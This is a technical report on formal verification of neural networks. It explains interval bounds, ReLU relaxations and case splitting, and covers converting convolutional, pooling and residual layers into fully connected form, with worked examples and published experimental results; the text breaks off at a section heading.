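# Verifying convolutional and recurrent neural networks: conversion to fully connected form and its limits

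## What is verified, and what convolution and recurrence add

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained network has a stated property on every input in a given set. Testing, the usual alternative, checks only a finite sample of inputs, so a network that scores well on a large test set can still go wrong on an input that differs from a test case by a change too small for a person to notice. A proof rules out such failures, but only for the property and the set of inputs it covers.

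The simplest networks to reason about are feedforward networks made of fully connected layers. A fully connected layer takes a vector $z_{i-1}$, multiplies it by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and applies an activation function to each entry of the result:

$$z_i = \sigma(W_i z_{i-1} + b_i)$$

The entries of $W_i$ can be any numbers, and many may be zero. Most of this literature uses the ReLU (rectified linear unit) activation function, $\max(0, x)$, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. "Feedforward" means that values pass only from each layer to the next.

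Researchers first built most verification methods for fully connected networks, but many networks in use have a different structure. Image classifiers contain convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights across an image, and recurrent networks carry a memory from one step of a sequence to the next. This report examines how far the methods for fully connected networks extend to these other networks.

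### The verification query

A verification query consists of an input condition $P$, a network $N$ and an unwanted output condition $Q$. The task is to determine whether some input $x$ satisfies $P$ while the output $N(x)$ satisfies $Q$. Such an input is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds. This turns proof into search, since a tool looks for a counterexample and proves the property by ruling out every possible one. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) states the same property positively, as the claim that every input in a set $\mathcal{X}$ has its output in a set $\mathcal{Y}$. $Q$ is then everything outside $\mathcal{Y}$.

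Local robustness is the standard example. A classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. Take an image $x_0$ that the network labels correctly as class $i^*$. The input condition allows every image in which no pixel differs from $x_0$ by more than a small amount $\epsilon$:

$$P:\ \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \epsilon \qquad\qquad Q:\ y_j \ge y_{i^*} \text{ for some } j \ne i^*$$

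With ten classes, a tool can split this into nine queries, one per rival class, so that each $Q$ is a single linear inequality.

A proof of local robustness shows that the label stays constant near $x_0$, but it does not cover images elsewhere. Nobody verifies the property we really want, that the network recognises dogs as dogs, because nobody can state it exactly. Bollig (2026) remarks in *Verification of Neural Networks* that anyone who could would probably not need the network. His lecture notes list other properties that can be stated exactly, including fairness (a loan decision does not change when only a sensitive feature changes) and the equivalence of a large network with a smaller one meant to replace it.

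A verifier returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". It is sound if it returns "holds" only when the property holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query in its class, never ending with "unknown" or reporting a violation that does not exist. Every method in the survey is sound, so a "holds" result is a proof. Not all are complete, because completeness takes a lot of computation.

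Liu and colleagues ran thirteen methods on a narrowed version of a property that earlier work had already proved for an aircraft-collision network. An incomplete method based on a convex relaxation returned "holds" in under a thousandth of a second. Reluplex, a complete method, took 2,911 seconds to return the same answer, and four other complete methods had not finished after 24 hours. An incomplete method that works with intervals took less than half a second but wrongly returned "violated". The implementations were written for teaching, so their times are a poor guide to those of optimised tools, but complete methods are typically much slower, and incomplete methods sometimes return wrong answers.

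### A small network by hand

The main techniques fit on a network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie between −1 and 1, and let

$$s_1 = x_1 + x_2, \quad s_2 = x_1 - x_2, \quad r_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(s_1), \quad r_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(s_2), \quad y = r_1 + r_2$$

The query asks whether $y$ can reach 2.5. (It cannot; its largest value is 2. The work lies in proving that without trying every input.)

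The method that needs the least computation finds interval bounds, a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, one layer at a time. The lower limit of a weighted sum uses the lower limit of each input with a positive weight and the upper limit of each input with a negative weight. For $s_2$ that gives $1 \cdot (-1) + (-1) \cdot 1 = -2$. The upper limit uses the opposite choices and is 2. The same limits hold for $s_1$. The ReLU turns the interval $[-2, 2]$ into $[0, 2]$, so $y$ lies somewhere in $[0, 4]$. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful, because the interval still contains 2.5. The method allows $r_1$ and $r_2$ to be large at the same time, but $r_1$ reaches 2 only at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, where $r_2$ is 0.

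Both neurons here are unstable, meaning that the input to the ReLU can be negative or positive somewhere in $P$. A neuron whose input is never negative just copies it, and one whose input is never positive always outputs zero. Either way the neuron is linear on the set and causes no trouble. For an unstable neuron with input limits $\ell < 0 < u$, the triangle relaxation replaces the equation $r = \mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ by three linear inequalities:

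$$r \ge 0, \qquad r \ge s, \qquad r \le \frac{u}{u-\ell}\,(s - \ell)$$

On a graph of $r$ against $s$ they enclose a triangle, with the bent line of the ReLU as two of its sides. The triangle is an over-approximation: it contains everything the neuron does and some things it does not. With $\ell = -2$ and $u = 2$ the last inequality reads $r \le (s+2)/2$, and so

$$y \le \frac{s_1 + 2}{2} + \frac{s_2 + 2}{2} = x_1 + 2 \le 3$$

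This bound is tighter than 4 because the relaxation accounts for both neurons depending on the same inputs, so $x_2$ cancels. It still does not exclude 2.5. At $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, the inequalities permit $r_1 = r_2 = 1.5$, although the network computes 1 for each.

A case split removes the slack. If $s_1 \le 0$, then $r_1 = 0$ and $y = r_2$, which the interval bounds already limit to 2. If $s_1 \ge 0$, then $r_1 = x_1 + x_2$ exactly, but the relaxation of $r_2$ still allows $y$ to reach 3 (at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$), so $r_2$ needs a split too. Within this case, $y = 2x_1 \le 2$ if $s_2 \ge 0$, and $y = x_1 + x_2 \le 2$ if $s_2 \le 0$. No case reaches 2.5, which proves the property.

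Two neurons have four combinations of active and inactive states, but the proof needed only three cases because a bound settled one branch before it had to be split again. Much of the engineering in complete verifiers aims to settle branches early more often.

### Why splitting is expensive

Each unstable neuron can double the number of cases, so a network with $n$ ReLUs may need $2^n$ of them. For 300 neurons that is about $2 \times 10^{90}$. This blow-up does not always happen, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that tools that enumerate the cases naively run into it in practice and can handle only very small networks.

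A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the problem, because verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues also state. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed "yes" in polynomial time. Verification queries with linear conditions belong to NP because, once the active or inactive status of every neuron is given, the remaining problem is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists.

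Verification is hard because even a network with one hidden layer can encode a logical formula made of clauses such as "A or B or not C". Deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true is a classic NP-complete problem. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. For each variable $x$ it computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(1-2x)$, which equals 1 only when $x$ is 0 or 1. For the sample clause it computes $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - A - B - (1 - C))$, which on such inputs is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. All these outputs can be at least 1 at once only if some assignment makes the whole formula true, and any such assignment achieves this, so a verifier that answers this query also decides the formula.

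NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so algorithms can still be fast on the queries people actually pose. For feedforward ReLU networks, the obstacle is running time rather than decidability. Bollig proves that an algorithm can decide every property of these networks that linear real arithmetic can express, that is, every statement built from linear inequalities, "and", "or", "not" and quantifiers over the real numbers.

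### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Reluplex was designed to do well on real queries despite the worst case. It extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs. Katz and colleagues represent each ReLU neuron by two variables, one for its input and one for its output. The search may temporarily violate the ReLU relation between them, much as simplex lets variables go outside their bounds. The algorithm then repairs violations one at a time and splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases only when necessary. In their experiments, many neurons needed neither repair nor splitting.

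The test case was an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft made up of 45 separate networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons. Liu and colleagues describe one of these networks as having five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five outputs. The inputs describe the positions and courses of two aircraft, and the outputs rank five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to various turns. Reluplex proved, among other things, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away. Earlier dedicated tools had verified networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

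Katz and colleagues call these networks fully connected in a stricter sense than the one above, meaning that their weight matrices contain no zeros. The encoding does not require this, since a zero weight only removes a term from a linear equation, so it was natural to ask which other networks it could represent.

### Convolution, pooling and recurrence

A convolutional layer applies the same small array of weights, the kernel, at every position of its input. Its input is usually an image with one or more channels (red, green and blue, say), and it has one kernel for each output channel $o$. With kernels of $k \times k$ positions, moved one pixel at a time, the layer computes

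$$Y_{o,i,j} = \sigma\Big(\beta_o + \sum_{c}\sum_{p=0}^{k-1}\sum_{q=0}^{k-1} K_{o,c,p,q}\, X_{c,\,i+p,\,j+q}\Big)$$

where $X$ is the input, $c$ runs over its channels, $K$ holds the kernel weights and $\beta_o$ is a bias. Designers use it because a useful local pattern, such as an edge, can turn up anywhere in a picture, and one kernel detects it everywhere. The saving in weights is large. On a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, a 3 by 3 kernel has nine weights and a bias, and produces 676 outputs.

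Pooling layers usually come after convolutions and shrink the image by summarising small windows of it. For windows of $k \times k$ positions that do not overlap, max pooling and average pooling compute

$$Y_{c,i,j} = \max_{0 \le p,q < k} X_{c,\,ki+p,\,kj+q} \qquad\text{and}\qquad Y_{c,i,j} = \frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{p=0}^{k-1}\sum_{q=0}^{k-1} X_{c,\,ki+p,\,kj+q}$$

Max pooling takes the largest value in each window, and average pooling takes the mean. Averaging is linear, so a verifier can handle it without case splits. Taking the maximum is nonlinear, but Liu and colleagues note that ReLUs can express it, since $\max(x, y) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y) + y$, and repeating this step handles a window of any size.

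A recurrent network takes in a sequence $x_1, x_2, \dots$ one item at a time and keeps a vector $h_t$, the hidden state, as its memory. The plain version updates the state by

$$h_t = f(W x_t + H h_{t-1} + b)$$

with an activation function $f$, a starting state $h_0$ that is usually zero, and an output that a further layer computes from $h_t$. Such networks suit speech, text and sensor readings, where the meaning of the present item depends on what came before. One step of the update is an ordinary fully connected layer whose input is $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$ side by side. The difficulty is that the same $W$, $H$ and $b$ serve at every step and that nothing in the formula fixes the number of steps. Copying the network once per step ("unrolling" it) gives a feedforward network for sequences of one chosen length. A property may have to hold for all lengths.

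Early verification research gave little attention to convolutional or recurrent networks. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (Kuper, Katz and colleagues, 2018), a short progress report by several of Reluplex's creators a year after Reluplex, discusses neither. It reports that verification had gone better with piecewise-linear functions, in which it includes ReLUs and max pooling, than with smooth ones such as the sigmoid. The team planned to cover a wider range of networks through piecewise-linear approximations. In initial experiments, their solver also handled networks with many narrow layers more easily than networks with a few wide ones. If the same holds for convolutional networks, their layers would make verification harder, because each has a great many neurons despite having few weights.

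Liu and colleagues exclude recurrent networks from their survey of verification methods, but not convolutional ones. They reshape any input that is not already a vector into one, and then treat every layer as a matrix, a bias and an activation function. For convolutional networks, they refer the reader to ImageStar, a way of representing sets of images. Their experiments on handwritten digits use fully connected networks, although convolution would be the obvious choice for that task.

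Bollig states more explicitly that a convolutional network fits the fully connected definition once the missing connections have weight 0. So for each architecture, we need to ask separately whether an exact reduction to fully connected form exists, and for which queries, and whether a verifier should use it. The second question matters because converting a convolution gives a matrix full of zeros and repeated numbers, which no longer shows that one small kernel produced it.

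## Converting a convolutional network into a fully connected one

A convolutional network can be reduced exactly to a fully connected one, and this exactness is the best argument for using the reduction. Let $N$ be a convolutional network, and let $N'$ be a fully connected network that takes the same pixels as a list instead of a grid and always gives the same output. If a verifier proves a property of $N'$, the property also holds for $N$. If it finds a counterexample, arranging the numbers back into a grid gives an image on which $N$ violates the property. The reduction therefore turns a sound verifier for fully connected networks into a sound verifier for convolutional ones, and it preserves completeness too. With an over-approximation, proofs still carry over, but counterexamples may be false alarms.

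Bollig's proof that an algorithm can decide every linear-arithmetic property of a feedforward ReLU network also covers convolutional ReLU networks, because each one computes the same function as some fully connected network.

Conversion also saves work, because a team with a good tool for fully connected layers only has to write a converter. Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz (2022), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks*, report that existing tools typically verify convolutional networks this way, but object that this wastes the compactness of the kernel. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025), which is about explaining networks rather than verifying them, uses the same conversion so that a method developed for fully connected layers applies unchanged to convolutional layers.

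### From kernel to matrix

*Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) gives the full conversion, which has four steps.

The first step is to flatten each layer's input and output. Reading the first channel row by row, then the second channel, and so on, turns an image with $c$ channels, height $h$ and width $w$ into a vector of $c \cdot h \cdot w$ numbers. Every layer must use the same order, because the output of one layer is the input of the next.

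The second step deals with padding. Many convolutional layers surround the image with a border of zeros so that the kernel can extend past its edges. Adding a border of $m$ zeros on each side is a linear operation, so a matrix $\tilde W^{p}$ can represent it. This matrix has one column for each original pixel and one row for each position in the enlarged image. Each column contains a single 1, which copies the pixel to its new position, and the rows for the border contain only zeros.

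The third step places the kernel. A second matrix, $\tilde W^{conv}$, has one row for each output value. The row holds the kernel weights in the columns of the pixels which that output depends on, and zeros everywhere else. Let $h' = h + 2m$ and $w' = w + 2m$ be the height and width of the enlarged image, and let the stride $s$ be the number of pixels by which the kernel moves each time. Counting everything from zero, the row for output position $(i, j)$ in channel $o$ has the weight $K_{o,c,p,q}$ in column

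$$c\,h'w' + (si + p)\,w' + (sj + q)$$

The last step repeats the bias. A convolutional layer has one bias per output channel, while a fully connected layer needs one per neuron, so the bias vector $\tilde v$ contains each channel's bias once for every position in that channel. Together the steps give

$$\tilde y = \sigma(\tilde W \tilde x + \tilde v), \qquad \tilde W = \tilde W^{conv}\, \tilde W^{p}$$

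which is the formula for a fully connected layer, with the activation function unchanged. The two sides agree because each row of $\tilde W$ multiplies the same pixels by the same weights as the convolution does, and only adds terms that are zero.

A small case shows the pattern. Take a 3 by 3 image, a 2 by 2 kernel with rows $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 4)$, stride 1 and no padding. The kernel fits in four places, so the matrix has four rows, and nine columns for the nine pixels:

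$$\tilde W = \begin{pmatrix} 1&2&0&3&4&0&0&0&0\\ 0&1&2&0&3&4&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&1&2&0&3&4&0\\ 0&0&0&0&1&2&0&3&4 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the first row, the zero between 2 and 3 is the weight on the top right pixel, which the kernel does not cover in its first position. If the pixels are 1 to 9 in reading order, the first row gives $1\cdot1 + 2\cdot2 + 3\cdot4 + 4\cdot5 = 37$, the same as the kernel gives over pixels 1, 2, 4 and 5. The remaining rows give 47, 67 and 77, which also match the convolution. With a bias of −50, both forms give −13, −3, 17 and 27 before the ReLU and 0, 0, 17 and 27 after it.

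With padding of 1, the same image grows to 5 by 5 and the output to 4 by 4. The padding matrix is 25 by 9, the kernel matrix 16 by 25 and their product 16 by 9. The first row of the product is a 4 followed by eight zeros, because when the kernel is in the top left corner, only its last weight lies on an original pixel.

The output-size formula in Zhang and Xu counts the padding once, although their padding matrix adds a border on both sides. For the padded example, it gives a 3 by 3 output. The usual formula, $(h + 2m - k)/s + 1$ for a kernel of height $k$, rounded down where necessary, gives the correct height of 4.

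An older rewriting looks similar but suits verification less well. Ma and Lu (2017), in *An Equivalence of Fully Connected Layer and Convolutional Layer*, cut the image into the patches that the kernel visits, write each patch as a row and multiply the result by the kernel written as a column:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1&2&4&5\\ 2&3&5&6\\ 4&5&7&8\\ 5&6&8&9 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1\\2\\3\\4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 37\\47\\67\\77 \end{pmatrix}$$

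This keeps the weight matrix small and repeats the pixels instead. Ma and Lu note that the product is efficient to compute but takes a lot of memory. The repetition can also create a problem for a verifier. The middle pixel, 5, appears in all four patches, so if the verifier treated the patches as separate inputs, it would also check cases where the four copies have different values, which no image can produce. Zhang and Xu's form avoids this problem because each pixel appears only once.

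### Pooling, normalisation and skip connections

The reduction also has to cover the other layers in a convolutional network. Average pooling is the easiest. Its matrix has one row per window, with the entry $1/k^2$ for each of the $k^2$ pixels in the window. Average pooling has no activation function, so multiplying its matrix into the next layer's weight matrix removes the pooling layer.

Batch normalisation also disappears. During training, this layer rescales each channel using the mean and variance of the current batch of examples. Once training has ended these numbers are constants, and the layer computes $\gamma (y - \mu)/\sqrt{\nu + \eta} + \delta$ for each channel, where $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the stored mean and variance, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are learned, and $\eta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Zhang and Xu mention only that the layer converts "in a similar manner".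 When it directly follows a convolution with kernel $K$ and bias $\beta$, the combined layer is a convolution with

$$K' = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\nu + \eta}}\,K, \qquad \beta' = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\nu + \eta}}\,(\beta - \mu) + \delta$$

so normalisation adds no neurons and no non-zero entries.

Max pooling is harder to convert. Zhang and Xu turn it into a layer whose activation function takes the maximum of several values. Their own verifier accepts this, but a tool that accepts only ReLUs needs $\max(a, b)$ rewritten as $a + \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a)$, an identity that Liu and colleagues note. A window of $k^2$ values takes $k^2 - 1$ such comparisons, so a $2 \times 2$ window takes three. In a strictly layered network, the value $a$ must also pass through the layer that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(b - a)$. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) does this with a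 second neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - \ell)$, where $\ell$ is a known lower bound on $a$. Adding $\ell$ to its output gives $a$. This neuron is always active, so it never needs a case split.

Max pooling is the one common layer whose conversion can make the search for a proof noticeably larger. Suppose 2 by 2 max pooling follows a convolutional layer whose output has 32 channels of 32 by 32 values. The convolutional layer has 32,768 ReLUs. The pooling has 8,192 windows, so converting it adds 24,576 comparison neurons, any of which may be unstable, and the same number of neurons that only pass a value on.

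A verifier that accepts other constraints besides ReLUs can do better. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018), in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, express the whole query as a mixed-integer linear program, that is, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Earlier encodings used one binary variable for each value in a pooling window. Theirs numbers the values in binary, so two binary variables, $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, are enough for a window of four. Label the values $x_{00}$, $x_{01}$, $x_{10}$ and $x_{11}$. For every label $ab$, the output $y$ must satisfy

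$$y \ge x_{ab} \qquad\text{and}\qquad y \le x_{ab} + M\,\big(|\delta_1 - a| + |\delta_2 - b|\big)$$

$M$ is a number so large that any upper limit containing it has no effect. The constraints are linear because $|\delta_1 - a|$ is $\delta_1$ when $a = 0$ and $1 - \delta_1$ when $a = 1$. Each setting of $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ removes $M$ from exactly one upper limit, the one with the matching label, so $y$ cannot exceed the value in that limit. Since $y$ must also be at least as large as all four values, the constraints can be satisfied only if the selected value is the largest, and $y$ then equals it.

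Another option is to put linear limits directly on the maximum. The upper limit in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) depends on the input $x_i$ with the largest upper limit $u_i$ and on the second largest upper limit $u_j$. If $x_i$ can never fall below $u_j$, the maximum is simply $x_i$. Otherwise the limit is

$$\max(x_1, \dots, x_n) \le \frac{u_i - u_j}{u_i - l_i}\,(x_i - l_i) + u_j$$

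where $l_i$ is the lower limit of $x_i$. It is not always tighter than the limit that comes from the ReLU rewriting. Let $x_1$ lie between 0 and 2 and $x_2$ between 0 and 1. The direct limit is $x_1/2 + 1$. The triangle relaxation of $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ gives $(2x_1 + x_2 + 2)/3$. Where both inputs are 0, the direct limit is 1 and the ReLU version is tighter at 2/3. Where both are as large as possible, the direct limit is exact at 2 and the ReLU version gives 7/3.

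The ReLU rewriting has worked well in practice. *CAPM* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a verifier built on it and reports that, in a favourable setting, the verifier succeeded on 98% of cases. Three other incomplete verifiers that support max pooling, PRIMA, DeepPoly and DeepZ, succeeded on 76%, 73% and 8%. CAPM was also faster. On the largest network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, PRIMA took 6.5 days to check 100 images and DeepPoly took three days. The comparison with a fourth tool, α,β-CROWN, is less informative. That tool splits the problem into cases when its first bounds fail, but Bai and colleagues counted every image that reached this stage as unverified, because the splitting needed more than 13 GB of graphics memory or more than five minutes per image.

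Skip connections, the remaining common component, add the input of a block of layers to its output, so that the block computes $x + f(x)$. If the block contains no activation function, the skip connection can be absorbed into the kernel. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) does this by adding 1 to the central kernel weight that links each channel to itself. Most real blocks contain a ReLU, which rules this out.

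For those blocks, *RMNet* (Meng, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) carries the input through the block alongside the ordinary computation. It adds kernels to the first convolution to copy each input channel unchanged. In a standard residual network the input comes from a ReLU and is never negative, so the ReLU inside the block leaves the copies unchanged, and the last convolution adds them to the output. The conversion is exact. If the block has as many channels inside as at its input, this doubles the number of neurons in the hidden layer, but the new neurons are always active and need no case splits. Where inputs can be negative, *RMNet* uses a different activation function that lets negative values through. A verifier could instead keep the ReLU and shift the copies by a lower limit, as with max pooling, because the inputs in a robustness query are bounded.

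The doubling may be hard to avoid. Mijoski and Karbevski (2026), in *Can an MLP Absorb Its Skip Connection Exactly?*, study blocks with $d$ inputs, $d$ outputs and one hidden layer of $N$ ReLUs without biases. They prove that a plain block with $N + d$ hidden neurons can generally reproduce the block with its skip connection, and that for almost every choice of weights a smaller one cannot. When $N = d$, this is the same doubling. The result does not strictly apply to convolutions, because their matrices contain many zeros and repeated weights and so fall in the negligible set of choices that "almost every" excludes. It also matters only for tools that require a plain stack of layers. A tool that works with linear constraints can encode $y = x + f(x)$ as one more linear equation for each output value.

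### The size of the matrix

The main drawback of conversion is the storage it requires. For example, a first layer might map a 32 by 32 image with three colour channels to 32 channels of the same size, using 3 by 3 kernels and padding of 1. This layer has $3 \cdot 3 \cdot 3 \cdot 32 = 864$ kernel weights, but its fully connected matrix has 32,768 rows and 3,072 columns, or 100,663,296 entries.

Nearly all of the matrix's entries are zero. Each output value depends on at most 27 inputs, and on fewer at the edge of the image. Along one dimension of the image, the middle of the kernel falls on a real pixel in all 32 positions, and each of its two ends does so in 31, which gives 94 pairs of output position and pixel. Over both dimensions there are $94^2 = 8{,}836$ pairs. With 3 input and 32 output channels, that makes 848,256 non-zero entries, or 0.84% of the matrix.

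At four bytes per number, the kernels take about 3.5 kilobytes and the full matrix about 403 megabytes. Zhang and Xu recommend sparse storage, which records only the non-zero entries and their positions and needs roughly 7 megabytes. The sparse matrix still has almost a thousand entries for each kernel weight.

The gap is wider in deeper layers, which have more input channels. A layer from 32 channels to 32 channels at the same resolution has 9,216 kernel weights, but its full matrix has more than a billion entries, of which about 9 million are non-zero. Doubling the height and width of the images does not change the kernel, but it multiplies the number of non-zero entries by about four and the size of the full matrix by sixteen. Storing the full matrix is therefore practical only for small images, but a tool can also compute its bounds directly from the kernel without building the matrix.

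Conversion does not change the number of ReLUs in a convolutional layer. The layer described above applies a ReLU to each of its 32,768 output values whether a kernel or a matrix computes them, and the same neurons are unstable on a given set of images. Case splits make complete verification exponential in the worst case, and converting the convolution does not enlarge that part of the problem. By the count above, conversion increases the number of weights to write out and store, but the solver still receives one linear equation per output value, with at most 27 terms, as it would if the tool read the convolution directly. This count does not show the significant blow-up in constraints that Ostrovsky and colleagues say the translation alone may cause. Conversion does, however, remove the information that the same 27 weights recur in every equation for a channel.

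### Verifiers built on conversion

Kouvaros and Lomuscio had a complete verifier of this kind in 2018. They write each row of the matrix as a linear constraint in a mixed-integer program, without ever forming the matrix itself, and prove that the network has the property exactly when the program has no solution. They study changes a camera might cause, such as a shifted, rescaled or brighter picture, and encode these as extra layers in front of the network.

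Their test network had 1,481 nodes and one convolutional layer, and classified handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection with 93% accuracy. For small changes in brightness and contrast, the tool reached an answer for all 100 test images, in 1.1 seconds on average, and found the network robust on two of them. For shifts of up to one pixel, it reached an answer for only five images within the limit of 200 seconds each, but for shifts of up to three pixels it did so for 63. They attribute the higher count for the wider range to the solver's internal optimisations. Another likely reason is that a wider range contains more counterexamples, so one is easier to find. Almost every answer in these tests was a counterexample, so the tests give little evidence of how long a proof takes. The tool was also slower on larger networks.

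Zhang and Xu's verifier computes a reachable set, which is the set of all outputs the network can produce from a given set of inputs. It describes such sets as hybrid zonotopes. An ordinary zonotope consists of all the points obtained by starting at a centre and adding a list of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. A constrained zonotope also requires these multipliers to satisfy some linear equations. A hybrid zonotope has a second list of vectors whose multipliers can only be −1 or 1:

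$$\{\, c + G^c \xi^c + G^b \xi^b \;:\; \xi^c \in [-1,1]^{n_g},\ \xi^b \in \{-1,1\}^{n_b},\ A^c \xi^c + A^b \xi^b = b \,\}$$

The binary multipliers can describe sets made of several pieces. In one dimension, $1.5\,\xi^b + 0.5\,\xi^c$ gives the numbers from −2 to −1 when $\xi^b = -1$ and those from 1 to 2 when $\xi^b = 1$, which no single interval can describe. The graph of an unstable ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so one binary multiplier can select between them. Zhang and Xu (2022) used this in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* to compute exact reachable sets for control systems that contain a fully connected network, and *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) also shows that such a network can be represented exactly.

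An exact description needs a binary multiplier for every unstable neuron, which soon becomes too many. The 2025 verifier therefore has a setting $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that controls which neurons it describes exactly. It first computes an interval for each neuron by bound propagation. A stable neuron needs only one straight piece. An unstable neuron with limits $\ell < 0 < u$ gets the exact bent line if zero lies well inside the interval, which means that $|\ell|/u$ and $u/|\ell|$ are both greater than $\gamma$. Otherwise it gets the triangle relaxation. This puts the binary multipliers on the neurons whose triangle would be loosest relative to the width of the interval. The verifier also removes neurons that have little influence on the next layer and adds an error term to compensate. Zhang and Xu prove that the resulting set always contains every reachable output, and that it is exact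 when $\gamma$ is 0 and only neurons that cause no error are removed.

The experiments used two convolutional networks for MNIST, with 1,000 random images for each, and compared the method with α-CROWN, an incomplete verifier that uses bound propagation. The perturbation darkens the image, although it is called a "brightening attack". Every pixel at or above a threshold may take any value from 0 to a small upper limit, and the other pixels stay unchanged. In the strongest version, pixels with a value of 200 or more (out of 255) drop to between 0 and 12.75, which blacks out the brightest strokes of the digit.

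| Network | Pixels affected | New value at most | Verified, Zhang and Xu | Verified, α-CROWN | Seconds, Zhang and Xu | Seconds, α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 245 and above | 2.55 | 86.2% | 86.2% | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Small | 230 and above | 3.83 | 80.9% | 80.9% | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Small | 200 and above | 12.75 | 69.2% | 67.9% | 1.75 | 0.59 |
| Large | 245 and above | 2.55 | 86.5% | 86.5% | 0.81 | 0.32 |
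| Large | 230 and above | 3.83 | 80.5% | 80.4% | 1.42 | 0.41 |
| Large | 200 and above | 12.75 | 68.8% | 66.7% | 3.60 | 0.66 |

For the two weaker perturbations, the methods verify almost the same number of images, and α-CROWN takes half the time or less. For the strongest, the hybrid zonotopes verify 13 more images out of 1,000 on the small network and 21 more on the large one, but take about three times as long on the small network and five and a half times as long on the large one. Zhang and Xu attribute the gain to the shape of the sets, because α-CROWN describes the outputs by intervals. If the correct class can score between 3 and 6 and a rival between 2 and 4, the intervals overlap even if the correct class scores higher on every image. A hybrid zonotope can record that the two scores rise and fall together.

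These results show that a verifier can convert a small convolutional network and still be about as precise as a good bound propagation tool, or slightly more precise. Because the comparison includes no complete verifier, it does not show how close either method comes to the exact answer. The 30.8% of images left unverified in the strongest test on the small network may be real failures of the network or cases where the set was too large.

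The second test used a CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and up to 32,768 neurons in a layer, which is closer to the size at which conversion becomes a burden. Zhang and Xu report how many neurons remained in each layer after the removal step and an average time of 3.19 seconds, but they give no verification rate or comparison with another tool. The test shows that the method runs on a network of this size, but not that it can verify one, because the reachable set it computes may still be too large to prove anything.

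## Computing bounds with the convolution itself

Bound propagation needs the result of multiplying by the converted matrix, but not the matrix itself, because a convolution computes the same result from the kernel. In *CNN-Cert*, Boopathy, Weng and colleagues (2018) therefore object to the habit of converting convolutional layers first, which they say can waste time.

A verifier can exploit the local connectivity of convolutional layers. Each neuron in such a layer depends only on a small window of the previous layer, and through it on a somewhat larger window of the layer before that. The part of the input image that can affect a neuron is its receptive field. Pixels outside the receptive field have coefficient zero in every bound on that neuron, so a verifier does not need to store those coefficients or multiply by them.

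### Interval bounds from two convolutions

Interval bounds are the simplest case. Instead of a lower and an upper limit for each value, store the centre $c$ of the interval and its radius $r$, which is half its width. For a kernel $K$ with bias $\beta$, the intervals before the activation function are

$$c' = K * c + \beta, \qquad r' = |K| * r$$

where $*$ is convolution and $|K|$ is the kernel with every weight replaced by its absolute value. The radius needs absolute values because a weight of −2 stretches an interval just as much as a weight of 2. Two ordinary convolutions therefore bound the whole layer.

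For example, take a 3 by 3 image whose pixels have centres 1 to 9 in reading order. The middle pixel is known exactly, and every other pixel can vary by 0.5 in either direction. The kernel has rows $(1, -2)$ and $(3, -1)$, and the bias is −4. Then

$$c' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1\\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad r' = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2\\ 2.5 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The four outputs lie in $[-3, 3]$, $[-1, 3]$, $[0.5, 5.5]$ and $[1, 7]$. The first two neurons are unstable, and the other two are always active. Multiplying by the 4 by 9 matrix would give the same intervals, since each of its rows contains the same four weights and five zeros.

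For the layer from 3 to 32 channels in the previous section, each convolution takes about 885,000 multiplications, while multiplying by the full matrix takes about 100 million. TorchLean, a library for the proof assistant Lean, defines interval bounds for a two-dimensional convolution with the convolution itself, one output position at a time.

### Pushing a linear bound backwards

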